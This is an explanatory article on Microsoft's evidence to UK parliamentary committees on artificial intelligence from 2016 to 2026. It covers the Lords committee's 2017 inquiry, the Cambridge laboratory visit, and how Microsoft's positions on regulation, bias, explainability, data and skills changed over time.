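# Microsoft's 2017 evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

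## The inquiry and the ways Microsoft took part

In 2017 Microsoft sent written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee was made up of thirteen members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and had nine months to study the technology and make recommendations. Microsoft's submission, reference number AIC0149, gave the company's views on ethics, skills and regulation. The committee cited it in its report, *AI in the UK*, published on 16 April 2018.

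Some committee members also visited Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, and the chairman met one of the company's policy directors. But nobody from Microsoft answered questions in a formal public session, where members can press a company on its written evidence.

### What a Lords select committee can do

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was an "ad hoc" committee, which has a single task and ceases to exist once it has reported. Some other select committees continue from one session of Parliament to the next. The House of Lords' procedural handbook, the *Companion to the Standing Orders*, counts a committee as a select committee if the House appoints its members by name from its own ranks.

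Such a committee can take evidence, hire specialist advisers and publish a report, but it cannot make law, and ministers can reject its recommendations. The government has undertaken to reply in writing, within two months of publication if possible, and the House normally waits for that reply before debating the report. The chairman presents a draft report, and members settle the wording by majority. Those who disagree can move amendments but cannot issue a minority report.

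Committees can also summon witnesses under their power to "send for persons, papers and records", and would report a refusal to the House as an apparent contempt. In practice, witnesses come voluntarily. House of Lords rules reserve a summons as a last resort for a witness who has turned down repeated invitations and whose evidence is vital.

The Lords used to set up one ad hoc committee a session but moved to four during the 2010–15 Parliament, according to Lords of the Blog's *Examining polling citizenship artificial intelligence* (2017). Members propose topics, a Liaison Committee chooses among them, and the House decides. Alongside AI, the topics for 2017–18 were citizenship; political polling and digital media; and how a 2006 Act on the countryside was working. The principle of an AI committee came before the House on 27 June 2017, and the list of members two days later. Parallel Parliament's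 copies of the official record, *Tuesday 27th June 2017* (2017) and *Thursday 29th June 2017* (2017), contain the texts of the motions.

The committee's remit was "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence", with a report due by 31 March 2018. The House allowed the committee to travel within the United Kingdom, which it did for the Cambridge visit. Its chair, Lord Clement-Jones, was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper and already co-chaired an all-party parliamentary group on AI. Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist, was the committee's main specialist adviser.

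### The call for evidence

The House of Lords published its *Call for evidence* (2017) on 19 July and accepted replies from anyone until 6 September. The committee asked for pragmatic solutions, practical examples and each respondent's own definition of artificial intelligence. It set a limit of six sides of A4, although in the instructions at the back of the document six pages are only "strongly preferred" and anything longer needs a one-page summary.

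The committee asked eleven questions under seven headings: the pace of technological change, the impact on society, public perception, industry, ethics, the role of the government, and lessons from other countries. Several directly concerned companies like Microsoft. The committee asked how to address "the data-based monopolies of some large corporations" (question 7) and when a lack of transparency in an AI system, or "black boxing", is acceptable and when it should not be allowed (question 9). It also asked whether the government should regulate AI and, if so, how (question 10). The question on preparing the public covered jobs, retraining and the skills most likely to be in demand.

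Respondents did not have to answer every question, and those who answered them all within the length limit had little more than half a page for each. A gap in any submission, including Microsoft's, is therefore weak evidence of what the respondent thought.

A company could send the committee a written submission without being invited. Submissions became the property of the committee, which decided whether to accept them as evidence and could then publish them. "Written evidence" means an accepted submission with a reference number. A company could give oral evidence only if the committee invited it.

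The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 oral sessions between October and December 2017. By coincidence, the numbered questions in the transcripts also run to 223, which can make the footnotes confusing.

### Microsoft's contacts with the committee

Microsoft's written evidence came first. On 11 October 2017, the day after the opening oral session, the committee published the submissions it had accepted so far. AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017) counted roughly 200 items and named Microsoft among the contributors. The House of Lords, in *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, put the total at 207 and listed Microsoft first among its examples, ahead of IBM and Fujitsu. The identifier AIC0149 does not mean that Microsoft's submission was the 149th, since the series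 runs up to AIC0248, well past the final count of submissions.

Six of the thirteen members visited Cambridge with Dr Jamnik on Thursday 16 November. They went first to Microsoft Research, where they heard presentations from staff, saw demonstrations and asked questions. They then visited two start-ups, Prowler.io and Healx, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university research group. The committee's note of the day, in an appendix to the House of Lords report, paraphrases the answers and does not record which member asked which question.

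Much less is on record about the third contact. The only account is a sentence in paragraph 7 of the report, where the committee wrote that its chairman had met "informally" with Carolyn Nguyen, Microsoft's Director of Technology Policy. The sentence gives no date or subject, and the appendices, which include notes of all four of the committee's outside visits, have none for this meeting. A biography of Nguyen from the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion body, describes work on internet governance and the digital economy, and earlier projects on privacy, machine learning and data ethics, all aimed at global policy-making. Any of these would have been a natural topic for the chairman of an AI inquiry, but whether they came up is a guess, and nobody can safely trace a passage of the report to this conversation.

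Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the committee, listed two demonstrations of Microsoft products in London in his declaration of interests. The first, on 9 May 2017, was of Soundscape, an audio navigation app for blind people, and took place before the committee existed. The second, on 25 July, six days after the call for evidence went out, was of the HoloLens headset and involved the charity Guide Dogs for the Blind. Neither demonstration counts as evidence to the inquiry. Lord Holmes was not among the six members who went to Cambridge.

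### The missing oral evidence

Microsoft gave the committee written evidence only. It does not appear in the contents list of the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, which holds the transcripts of all the sessions and has an entry for every witness or organisation. Other technology companies did give oral evidence. IBM, the British accounting-software company Sage and the German business-software company SAP shared a session, and the chipmaker NVIDIA appeared in another with an academic and a technology centre. Microsoft also has no asterisk in the House of Lords report's list of witnesses, where one asterisk marks oral evidence alone and two mark both oral and written evidence.

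| Company | Written evidence | Oral evidence | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AIC0149 | None | – |
| Google | AIC0225 | None | – |
| DeepMind | AIC0234 | None | – |
| IBM | AIC0160 | James Luke, Chief Technology Officer for the Public Sector | 76–84 |
| Sage | AIC0159 | Kriti Sharma, Vice President of Artificial Intelligence and Bots | 76–84 |
| SAP | None | Andrew de Rozairo, Vice President, Customer Innovation and Enterprise Platform | 76–84 |
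| NVIDIA | AIC0212 | Timothy Lanfear, head of a regional engineering team | 38–45 |

Microsoft gave no oral evidence, but this does not show that it refused, because the witness list records only who gave evidence, not who declined or was never asked. Google and its London AI subsidiary DeepMind also gave only written evidence, and Amazon, Apple and Facebook are not on the list. The committee visited DeepMind in September and Microsoft in November. It may have felt that these visits made hearings unnecessary, though it did not say so.

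A hearing leaves a different record from a visit. Lord Clement-Jones read out the terms at the start of each hearing. On 28 November, he told the witnesses that the session was open to the public and webcast live, and that a verbatim transcript would follow on the parliamentary website. Witnesses could correct errors in the transcript and send in further written evidence to clarify a point. Anyone can therefore look up what the peers asked IBM and how its witness replied, including any question he sidestepped.

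There is no transcript of Microsoft staff answering members' questions in the 2017–18 inquiry. The only account is the committee's paraphrase from Cambridge. Microsoft prepared its formal evidence itself, and no published exchange shows a peer asking what the company's general written commitments would mean in a particular case. Members of the Lords have since questioned Microsoft on AI in public, as the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) show.

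### The Commons session of June 2016

A year earlier, on 28 June 2016, a Microsoft witness had answered a different parliamentary committee's questions about AI, and the two occasions are easy to confuse. The earlier session was part of an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence by the Science and Technology Committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber. Microsoft had also sent that inquiry written evidence. The exchange is at questions 118 to 159 of the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2016).

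Dave Coplin spoke for the company, alongside Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB Robotics. Coplin told the MPs he had made up his own title, Chief Envisioning Officer. He objected to talk of humans against machines and preferred to ask how technology could help people achieve more. On skills, he thought that teaching science without art and creativity would fall short. Though optimistic, he was open to regulation. He wanted the people who write algorithms to be accountable for the results, and the rules behind an outcome to be open to inspection. He also warned that programmers' biases would enter their systems, and he said government would have to set a baseline of law.

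Jim Dowd, one of the MPs, asked a dozen questions about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Members of the public had taught it to say offensive things, and it lasted only 16 hours. Dowd asked how a company with so many clever people had failed to foresee this. Coplin called the company "a bit too naive" and explained that Tay had not gone through the same checks as a product because it was a research project. He said that, given the chance again, he would do the same thing but with filters.

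Later the chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked how far Microsoft had got with verifying and validating systems that continue to learn. Coplin replied that, at least on the specifics, "It is not an area I am that familiar with." A company is unlikely to volunteer an answer like that in a written submission. Coplin was also only one witness, and he moved between his own beliefs and Microsoft's, so the session is a poor guide to what the company would have told the Lords in 2017.

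## What Microsoft told the committee in writing and in Cambridge

The text of Microsoft's written evidence is hard to find. The link to AIC0149 in the footnotes of the House of Lords report did not open in late 2026, and UK Parliament's *Written evidence volume* (2018), the online catalogue entry for the collected submissions, gives only a date and the committee's name. Some of the content appears in paragraphs 100 and 205 of the report, which cite the submission, and in Microsoft's April 2018 article *Ethics in AI is crucial but so is education*. Together these sources contain four points, on computing teachers, bias, intelligible AI and the public sector, each about a sentence long and with little of the reasoning behind it.

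The Cambridge visit is better documented. The committee's note devotes about two pages to Microsoft.

### The written submission

Microsoft's surviving point on skills is that it was "vital that teachers continue to be supported" so that they could teach "the new curriculum" as well as possible. This was probably the computing curriculum that schools in England introduced in 2014, which gave more weight to programming than the subject it replaced. Microsoft's article attributed the line to "conversations with Microsoft" mentioned in the committee's report, so the line may not come from AIC0149. But the note of the Cambridge visit contains nothing like it, and it reads like written prose, so the submission is the more likely source.

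This request to government is vague. It includes no sum of money, number of teachers or training scheme, and it does not commit Microsoft to anything. The company did give a figure for its own training work, but only in April 2018, when Cindy Rose, the chief executive of Microsoft UK, said it was training 30,000 public servants in digital skills free of charge. That figure is checkable, but Rose gave it after the inquiry had ended, and it covers public servants rather than teachers.

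In its questions on ethics, the committee invited respondents to discuss privacy, consent, safety, diversity and the effect on democracy. Microsoft said its submission stressed that AI must avoid bias if society was to trust it. To show how bias arises, the committee gave the example of an employer that trains a system on the records of past job applicants. The system learns what the successful applicants had in common. If past interviewers rejected people because of their age or ethnicity, the system can learn to do the same.

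In the 2018 article, Microsoft listed healthcare, criminality, credit ratings and employment as areas where AI could reproduce cultural biases, and it favoured diverse research teams to make systems more inclusive. The article doesn't establish that the 2017 submission made either point. It is also unclear whether Microsoft offered in 2017 to test its training data, publish the results or let outsiders audit its systems. Other witnesses made proposals of this kind to the committee. Sandra Wachter, an expert on data protection law, suggested audits backed by some form of certification, and Kriti Sharma of Sage asked for more government funding to turn research on bias into usable products.

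The best-documented point in Microsoft's written evidence is about intelligibility, the committee's general term for how far people can understand an AI system. The committee distinguished two ways to achieve it. Technical transparency means that experts can see how a system is built, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means that the system can give the information and logic behind a particular decision. If a bank published all the code of its lending software, a rejected applicant might still not learn why they were rejected, because the outcome also depends on the input data and how the system processed them.

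The committee placed Microsoft's evidence under explainability. Microsoft, Google and IBM had all told it they were committed to developing interpretable machine learning, which for Microsoft included developing best practices for intelligible AI systems. Of the four surviving points, only this one describes something Microsoft would do itself. It is also partly checkable, because people could see whether Microsoft published such practices. But the committee's summary includes no deadline, no description of the practices and no promise that Microsoft's own products would follow them. Google's equivalent had a name, Glassbox, which people could look up.

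The summary also doesn't show how Microsoft answered the committee's question about when "black boxing" is acceptable. A company that develops good practice could still hold almost any view on that, including that no system should be banned for being opaque. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, answered more directly. He thought a system whose decisions nobody can explain in advance might be acceptable if the benefits to society were large and any losses could be compensated, but that transparency should be required where fundamental rights were at risk.

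Fourth, Microsoft argued for using AI in government, saying that it could make policy decisions better informed and that innovative uses could help with public and societal challenges. As the committee summarised it, this argument was about the quality of decisions, while other respondents talked about money. The trade association techUK, for example, estimated that AI "virtual agents" could save the public sector £4 billion a year. Microsoft sells software to public bodies, so it had a commercial interest in the government agreeing. The committee's summary includes no example of a decision that AI had improved, although the House of Lords call for evidence had asked for practical examples and the submission may well have contained some.

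These passages do not show whether Microsoft's written evidence favoured rules written specifically for AI or relying on existing law and the regulator of each sector. They also do not cover access to data or who should be liable when an AI system causes harm.

The gap on data is especially unfortunate because the committee's report named Microsoft, along with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, as one of the companies commonly called tech giants. IBM's recorded answer to the question on data monopolies was that competition authorities should deal with any dominance after it arose, instead of regulating AI in advance. Microsoft may have agreed, since the two companies had similar interests, but that is only a guess.

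### The visit to Microsoft Research

The House of Lords note of the visit lists five people from Microsoft. Christopher Bishop, the laboratory's director, and Abigail Sellen, its deputy director, met the members with David Frank, a government affairs manager. Iain Buchan, director of healthcare research, and Cecily Morrison, a researcher in human experience and design, later gave presentations.

Bishop described Microsoft Research as an arm's-length part of the company, somewhere between business and academia. The Cambridge laboratory was twenty years old and employed designers and social scientists as well as engineers. It had recently opened a wet laboratory for experiments in programmable biology. Bishop said that the laboratory was careful not to "hoover up" the best computer science academics, because it depended on universities to train future researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute,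 a research centre at Oxford, had warned in its evidence to the inquiry that high salaries in industry made it hard for universities and government to recruit AI experts. The committee recorded no limit on hiring to back Bishop's assurance, so it is hard to see how anyone could have held the laboratory to it.

When asked, Bishop said AI was overhyped. But he also thought software development was going through a transformation, which he compared to the moment when people first noticed Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

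The easiest statement to check in the note of the visit is that Microsoft did not use its customers' data to develop its own systems. According to the note, it used data that its staff generated, for example to build Clutter, a feature of the Outlook email program. The claim is broad, and the note gives only that one example. The committee's paraphrase also leaves unclear whether the claim covered only the laboratory's projects or every AI product that Microsoft sold.

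### Sellen's three principles

Sellen presented the ethical side of the laboratory's work under three overarching principles:

- partnership with humans, not replacement of them;
- human values at the centre of the laboratory's applications;
- a strong focus on a wide range of ethical considerations, including human autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

The four terms in the last principle, familiar from medical ethics, mean letting people make their own decisions, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. In its 2018 article, Microsoft repeated the three principles and quoted part of the last one in the same words as the committee's note, so the article is not an independent record of what Sellen said.

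The principles are so general that it is difficult to tell which projects the laboratory would turn down, or who would decide when two of the considerations conflicted. Only partnership comes close to ruling anything out, and what it would rule out depends largely on what counts as replacing someone.

Sellen named more specific areas where progress was needed: the imbalances of power that AI might create, the "black box" nature of many systems, bias in algorithms, and getting AI tools to as many people as possible. The written evidence also covers bias and intelligibility, but its four surviving points do not include the concern about power. That concern is interesting coming from a company of Microsoft's size, though the committee did not record whose power she meant or what she would do about it.

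Sellen, whose background was in cognitive psychology, also criticised how universities and schools teach computer science. She thought computer scientists did most of the teaching, with too little from other disciplines, and that the field therefore concentrated on making AI systems intelligent and neglected making them intelligible. Microsoft later called for teachers "from many backgrounds" to lead computer science education, but for a different reason. It hoped to attract more women and a wider range of ethnic and social groups, while Sellen was concerned with what students learn.

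On the black box problem, Sellen told members that some researchers wanted to move away from complex deep learning models towards "additive" ones, and that Microsoft Research was exploring this. In its simplest form, an additive model gives each input its own separate contribution and adds them up:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, each x is an input and each f is a curve that the model learns from data. If the model estimates a patient's risk of illness, x₁ might be age and x₂ blood pressure, and a doctor can see from the curve for age how much it adds to the risk. A deep neural network combines its inputs repeatedly through many layers, so nobody can read the effect of age from a single curve. The simple additive model misses effects that depend on a combination of inputs, such as harm from a drug that is dangerous only for people with a certain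 condition, unless its designers add terms for them.

This is more specific than the phrase "best practices for intelligible AI", because it describes a technical approach in which developers build a model that people can understand from the start, instead of adding a tool that tries to explain an opaque one. But a company can research this approach without committing to use it in products.

### Healthcare and accessibility

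Buchan spoke about using AI and new kinds of patient data to improve healthcare. In Microsoft's analysis, many family doctors around the world relied on crude "dashboards" that showed what was going wrong with patients' health but not what to do about it. Buchan suggested that changes in diet and lifestyle alone, with help from something like a smartphone app, might reverse type 2 diabetes in 5–10% of cases. He presented this as a possibility, not a trial result. He also said that trust was essential, and that researchers and hospitals needed organising principles for working together.

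Members then saw InnerEye, software to help cancer specialists analyse scans. Before radiotherapy, highly qualified oncologists normally mark the tumour and the organs to protect on the scan by hand, which takes from 90 minutes to two days. InnerEye analysed a test scan in 20 seconds. The researchers expected this to cut costs substantially, which would allow more scans during a course of treatment and more accurate targeting.

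The researchers added that the software was not perfect and that oncologists would generally need to check and amend its work. The 20 seconds therefore exclude the time spent on corrections, and the committee recorded no figures for the software's accuracy or for how long the checking took. The researchers offered the need for checking as evidence that AI would augment human workers and not replace them. That seems fair for a single scan, but whether a hospital would need fewer oncologists would depend on how many more scans it decided to take.

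In answer to follow-up questions, the researchers said that InnerEye did not rely on deep learning, so they could train it on data from fewer than 200 people. They generally used older datasets, which raised fewer privacy issues. The system could also have learned from oncologists' corrections, but Microsoft had not pursued this because of the privacy implications, and the researchers said it would require new frameworks. The decision to give up a possible improvement for an ethical reason is better evidence of the laboratory's values than the principles are.

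Morrison and Frank presented the laboratory's work for disabled people, and argued that many of the features would also be useful to others. They showed two products for blind people. Seeing AI, which the committee's note calls "SeeingEye", is an app that describes what a smartphone's camera is pointing at. It could identify food from a barcode, and could recognise particular people if the user had registered them. Project Torino was a kit for teaching the basics of coding to blind children in primary school. Children used cords to join plastic hubs, and connected them to a computer to compose music or tell a story. The note introduces both products as "AI-powered", but nothing in its description of Torino involves machine learning. Torino's relevance to the inquiry had more to do with education.

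### The committee's questions and Microsoft's answers

Most of what Microsoft is known to have told the inquiry about its own technology comes from the visit. The table lists the surviving points from the written evidence beside the note, in the order of the committee's eleven questions. "Not established" means that the surviving points are inconclusive, and Microsoft may have answered the question in full.

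| Question | Written evidence | Cambridge visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State of AI and its future | Not established | Software development is being transformed |
| 2. Is the excitement warranted? | Not established | AI is overhyped |
| 3. Preparing the public | Support for teachers (probable source) | Computer science teaching needs other disciplines |
| 4. Who gains and who loses | Not established | AI tools should reach as many people as possible |
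| 5. Public understanding | Not established | Nothing recorded |
| 6. Sectors that benefit | Public sector | Healthcare |
| 7. Data monopolies and safeguards | Not established | Staff data used, not customers' data |
| 8. Ethics | Avoiding bias | Three principles; bias; imbalances of power |
| 9. Black boxes | Best practices for intelligible AI | Research on additive models |
| 10. Role of government, regulation | AI in the public sector; view on regulation not established | No view on regulation recorded |
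| 11. Lessons from abroad | Not established | Nothing recorded |

The visit did little to clarify Microsoft's views on regulation. The closest the committee's note comes to the subject is a remark that InnerEye would need new frameworks before it could learn from doctors' corrections, and the committee did not record whether the researchers meant legislation, official guidance or agreements with hospitals. When the committee visited DeepMind in September, by contrast, people there said they worried that government might regulate the technology too early, and they discussed a "kite mark", a label for AI products that met an agreed standard.

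The Microsoft part of the note does not mention liability either, even though InnerEye was an obvious reason to discuss it. If the software marks a healthy organ as a target and the oncologist misses the mistake, the patient might have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or Microsoft. Members heard about liability later that day at Prowler.io, where the founders said they needed to be able to trace their systems' decisions partly to get liability insurance.

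## What became of these positions, 2018 to 2026

On 24 April 2018, eight days after the House of Lords report came out, Microsoft posted an article welcoming it. Cindy Rose, the chief executive of Microsoft UK, was pleased that the committee had put the UK "at the forefront of AI" and thought it crucial to develop the technology "according to strong ethical guidelines". The article reproduced the committee's proposed AI Code, five principles meant as the basis for a shared ethical framework, but neither Rose nor the article committed Microsoft to adopting it.

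Microsoft's article didn't mention two recommendations that could have worked against its interests. The committee had urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, to review whether big technology companies were monopolising data. It also considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this requirement delayed some uses of deep neural networks. The article was a short piece of publicity, so the omissions don't show that Microsoft objected to either recommendation, though it mentioned three of the products that committee members had seen in Cambridge.

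Rose was most specific about training. Microsoft's free programme to train 30,000 public servants was already running when she mentioned it, and she said the company was also making sure everyone in the UK could get free digital literacy training online. She gave no end date and did not say how much training a person needed to count towards the total. The Microsoft witnesses who appeared before Parliament in 2023 and 2026 did not mention the programme, and it is unclear whether the company reached 30,000.

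The article also quoted *The Future Computed*, a book Microsoft had released earlier in 2018, in which the company wrote that technology had been creating, eliminating and changing jobs for 250 years and that this was "certain to continue". This is franker than the principle of partnership that Abigail Sellen had presented in Cambridge, because Microsoft accepted that some jobs would disappear.

### The government's response

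Ministers replied to the committee in June 2018 in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*. On intelligibility, they agreed that transparency mattered but thought that too much emphasis on it could deter development, and that achieving it could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. The health department objected that the committee's limit on unexplainable systems was too broad, because many diagnostic tools would rely on deep learning.

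The department preferred techniques that reduce the black box problem or work around it. One shows how much weight an algorithm gives to each input. Another, the counterfactual, tells people what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. This response left companies free to develop good practice at their own pace, as Microsoft had offered to do in 2017.

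Microsoft had also raised the issue of bias. Ministers acknowledged that training data could introduce it, and promised to make developers aware of the risk and to train and recruit a more diverse workforce. The committee had also wanted a publicly funded challenge to produce tools for auditing training data, with applications by spring 2019, but the government's reply on bias did not mention the challenge.

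### Regulation: from uses to models

No record of Microsoft's view on regulation survives from 2017, so the nearest earlier statement for comparison is Dave Coplin's 2016 remark to MPs about a baseline of law.

Hugh Milward, Microsoft UK's general manager for corporate, external and legal affairs, was much more definite when he spoke to the Science and Technology Committee on 22 February 2023 (transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The chatbot ChatGPT was less than three months old, and Microsoft had recently invested billions of dollars in its developer, OpenAI.

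Milward wanted the UK to regulate the uses of AI rather than AI itself. He gave the example of facial recognition, saying the same technology could find a cancer in a scan, a missing child or a military target. If Parliament restricted the technology, he argued, patients would lose the cancer scans. He added that the UK could not control how China develops AI, but could control how people use it in Britain.

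Katherine Fletcher, one of the MPs, asked whether the same regulation could work for both simple and advanced AI, which she compared to a Model T Ford and a Bugatti Veyron. Milward said it could, and that it could also cover more advanced AI invented later. He recommended broad principles like those that Mary Warnock's inquiry had drawn up for human embryology, which still applied after the science had advanced. When asked which countries the UK could learn from, he called the European Union "a model of how not to do it".

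Microsoft published a five-point plan for governing AI in May 2023 and adapted it for Britain in *Governing AI*. The British version is undated, but Microsoft wrote parts of it before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 and parts afterwards. The company still wanted each sector's regulator to apply existing law to AI applications, but it also wanted government to license the most powerful models and the datacentres that run them.

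It also proposed new legislation for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. Government would decide which systems were high-risk, and their operators would have to build in "safety brakes" and test them regularly.

Owen Larter, Microsoft's director of public policy for responsible AI, argued for licensing before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November 2023, about two weeks after the summit. He said that licences should apply to models more capable than those then available, because someone might use such a model to carry out a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon more easily (*Large language models*, 2023). Developers would have to show that they had tested a model thoroughly before release, dealt with the risks they found and protected it against theft.

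Microsoft had therefore changed its position on models but not on applications. Requiring a developer to get a licence before anyone has used its model means regulating the AI itself, which Milward had argued against. Microsoft said that a year of work with the most advanced models had convinced it that the law should be structured around the layers of the technology.

Microsoft changed its mind, and better models gave it a reason to. Larter pointed out that the transformer, the design behind large language models, dated only from 2017, the year of Microsoft's evidence to the Lords. OpenAI released GPT-4 three weeks after Milward spoke. But Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner when Milward spoke, and he had offered his rule as one that would survive new inventions.

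Rob Sherman of Meta, who appeared beside Larter, doubted that licensing was a good idea. He thought only large companies like Microsoft and Meta could afford to get approval in advance, so licences would limit competition. He preferred a system in which companies assess their own models against agreed standards and document the results, and a regulator checks the work afterwards. Larter did not respond to this in the session. Sherman's objection about competition is serious because Microsoft runs the kind of datacentre it wanted the government to license.

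By 2026 Microsoft's request was milder, at least in its wording. Ginny Badanes, general manager of its Tech for Society programme, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, recorded in the uncorrected transcript *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the UK had made "a sensible start". Asked what the committee should recommend, she called for "interoperable risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems", as well as work on labelling AI-generated content. "Interoperable" rules are compatible across borders, so a company doesn't have to start again in each country.

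Badanes did not mention licences, but her "obligations" could include them, so this may be a change of emphasis rather than a retreat. She worried most that countries were making inconsistent rules. She said Microsoft could cope ("we are big companies; we will figure it out"), but feared that such rules would fail to deal with the risks themselves. She cited international air safety as a precedent for common standards.

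The company had also begun to talk about more extreme risks. In 2023 Fletcher asked Milward about "long-term planning algorithms", systems cleverer than people that might pursue a goal by disastrous means. Milward replied that he did not know what one was and that Microsoft was not developing one. In 2026 Badanes described a company framework for advanced models that covered chemical and biological risks, cyber operations, advanced autonomy and loss of human control. She thought human extinction was unlikely but serious enough to need international planning.

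Microsoft wrote to the Joint Committee on Human Rights again on 16 March 2026, and the committee published the letter three days later as *Correspondence from Microsoft on AI, 16 March 2026* (2026). At the hearing, Badanes had offered to write about what the company had learned from checking ages on its Xbox gaming service, so the letter may cover that. Parliament's catalogue lists the subject only as AI, which is not enough to infer a change of policy.

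### UK law in 2026

In June 2026 the UK still had no general AI law. In February, Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had remits relating to AI and none was dedicated to it. An Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill had been before the Lords in the 2024–26 session, but on 4 June Lord Holmes, a member of the 2017 committee, was still calling in debate for a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

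Older and narrower laws do apply to AI. Badanes mentioned the Human Rights Act and data protection law, and she supported the UK's action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Microsoft backed changes to the criminal law to deter people from using AI to make intimate images of others without their consent. But the UK still had no statute like the one Microsoft had proposed in 2023, which would have required licences for powerful models. The UK's arrangements were closer to what Milward had asked for than to what Larter had asked for.

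### Ethics: partnership and bias

Microsoft continued to say that AI should work with people, and named a product after the idea. Milward told MPs that AI was "a co-pilot, not an autopilot", and Larter described the Copilot assistants that Microsoft was selling to office workers and programmers. He said the programmers' version had already raised software engineers' productivity by 50%. An employer could use that gain to produce more software or to hire fewer engineers, so the figure does not show whether AI is replacing people. Larter accepted that AI would affect employment and said that people would need support in moving between jobs.

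Microsoft's position on bias became less absolute and more detailed than in 2017. Milward said AI could not correct society's biases but should not amplify them. Badanes said it was difficult ever to ensure that a system had no bias, and explained how Microsoft looked for it. Teams check whether any groups are missing from the training data or misrepresented in it. They also measure a system's accuracy separately for different groups, because a good average can hide poor results for some of them. Sensitive uses also receive extra review within the company.

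These methods fill some of the gap left by the general principles of 2017, but Badanes gave no test results, and Microsoft was still reviewing its own work. Five years after Microsoft had supported diverse research teams, Dawn Butler, an MP on the 2023 committee, asked whether the people who tested its products before release were diverse. Milward replied, "I actually don't know the answer to that."

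Peter Swallow, another MP, asked Badanes how Microsoft could control bias when other companies' models powered Copilot. She replied that Microsoft had more control over its own, smaller models. She said it put other companies' models through similar checks, but only when deploying them, since it had not trained them. In Cambridge in 2017, by contrast, members had mostly seen software built by Microsoft's own researchers.

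### From explanations to disclosure

Microsoft's 2017 commitment to intelligible AI changed more than the company's witnesses acknowledged. None of the later witnesses mentioned the additive models Sellen had discussed in Cambridge. Milward instead pointed to the numbered references that Microsoft had added to its Bing chatbot so that users could look up the source of each claim. Larter described "transparency notes", in which Microsoft tells customers what a system can do, where it performs badly and which uses to avoid.

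A reference shows where a statement may have come from, and a transparency note describes a system in general. Both are useful, but neither gives someone the reasons for a decision about them, which is what the Lords committee meant by explainability.

Badanes said that people deserve to know when AI has materially shaped an outcome that affects their rights, such as a decision about a job. This is wider than the safeguard ministers described in 2018, which covered significant decisions made solely by automated processing. She did not say that people should also be given the system's reasoning.

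The shift fits the technology, since large language models are much harder to interpret than an additive model, and Badanes admitted that getting consistently truthful answers from them was "incredibly difficult". But Microsoft did not tell Parliament that it had given up on explaining individual decisions, or say why its witnesses now talked about sources and labels.

### Data and market power

Microsoft had said in Cambridge that it did not develop its systems with customers' data. In 2023 Milward made a related point about companies that build services on Microsoft's AI, saying that Vodafone's data was entirely separate from Lloyds' and that the two companies' systems did not learn from each other. But when Aaron Bell, who was chairing, asked whether Microsoft's staff could read what people typed into Bing, Milward replied that search was not encrypted.

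The main argument about data later moved to published work, which the 2017 statement had not covered. Lord Foster of Bath asked Larter twice whether a company that trains a model on copyrighted material for profit should pay the owners, and Larter did not answer yes or no either time. He supported an exception in UK copyright law for text and data mining, and cited the EU and Japan as precedents, although Milward had used the EU as an example of how not to regulate AI.

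Larter argued that models need large datasets to be effective and safe. He also warned that if data became very hard to obtain, only very large companies could train models. Sherman had used the same competition argument against licences, and here it supported what Microsoft wanted.

In 2026 the CMA raised a concern about Microsoft similar to Sellen's about imbalances of power. According to a parliamentary question of 29 May in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2026), the regulator had found that the rapid integration of AI into Microsoft's business software risked distorting competition. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government was committed to a competitive digital economy. The CMA's concern was about software, while the Lords committee had worried about data.

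### Skills and the public sector

Microsoft kept asking for better skills, but its new pledge was for workers rather than schoolteachers. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft promised a "multi-million-pound investment" to train one million people in Britain to build and work with AI, as part of a package that included £2.5 billion for datacentres over three years. Larter did mention schools, and wanted children to learn both to build AI and to use it.

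The pledge to train one million people was more than 33 times the size of the 2018 pledge to train 30,000 public servants, but the two covered different kinds of training. The new one included courses on using AI at work, whose students are potential customers for Copilot. Larter's stated reason for the pledge was that AI would make such a difference to people's work that everyone should be able to use it.

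Microsoft also continued to argue for AI in government, and now gave examples. Milward suggested that departments could use it to find clauses in bills and policies across Whitehall. Larter said that the NHS was working with the Cambridge laboratory on AI to help prepare radiotherapy, the task that members had watched InnerEye perform in 2017. He expected it to reduce waiting lists but gave no figures.

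Milward's best example of how AI could inform decisions was a Microsoft project in India that combined satellite images with temperature records to predict where a heatwave would hit houses with tin roofs. Local workers could then lay sacking on the roofs to cool them and save lives. Butler said nobody needed AI to know that a house with a tin roof gets hot. Milward replied that a charity with limited resources still had to know where and when to send them, and that although this could arguably be done with pen and paper, a computer was quicker.
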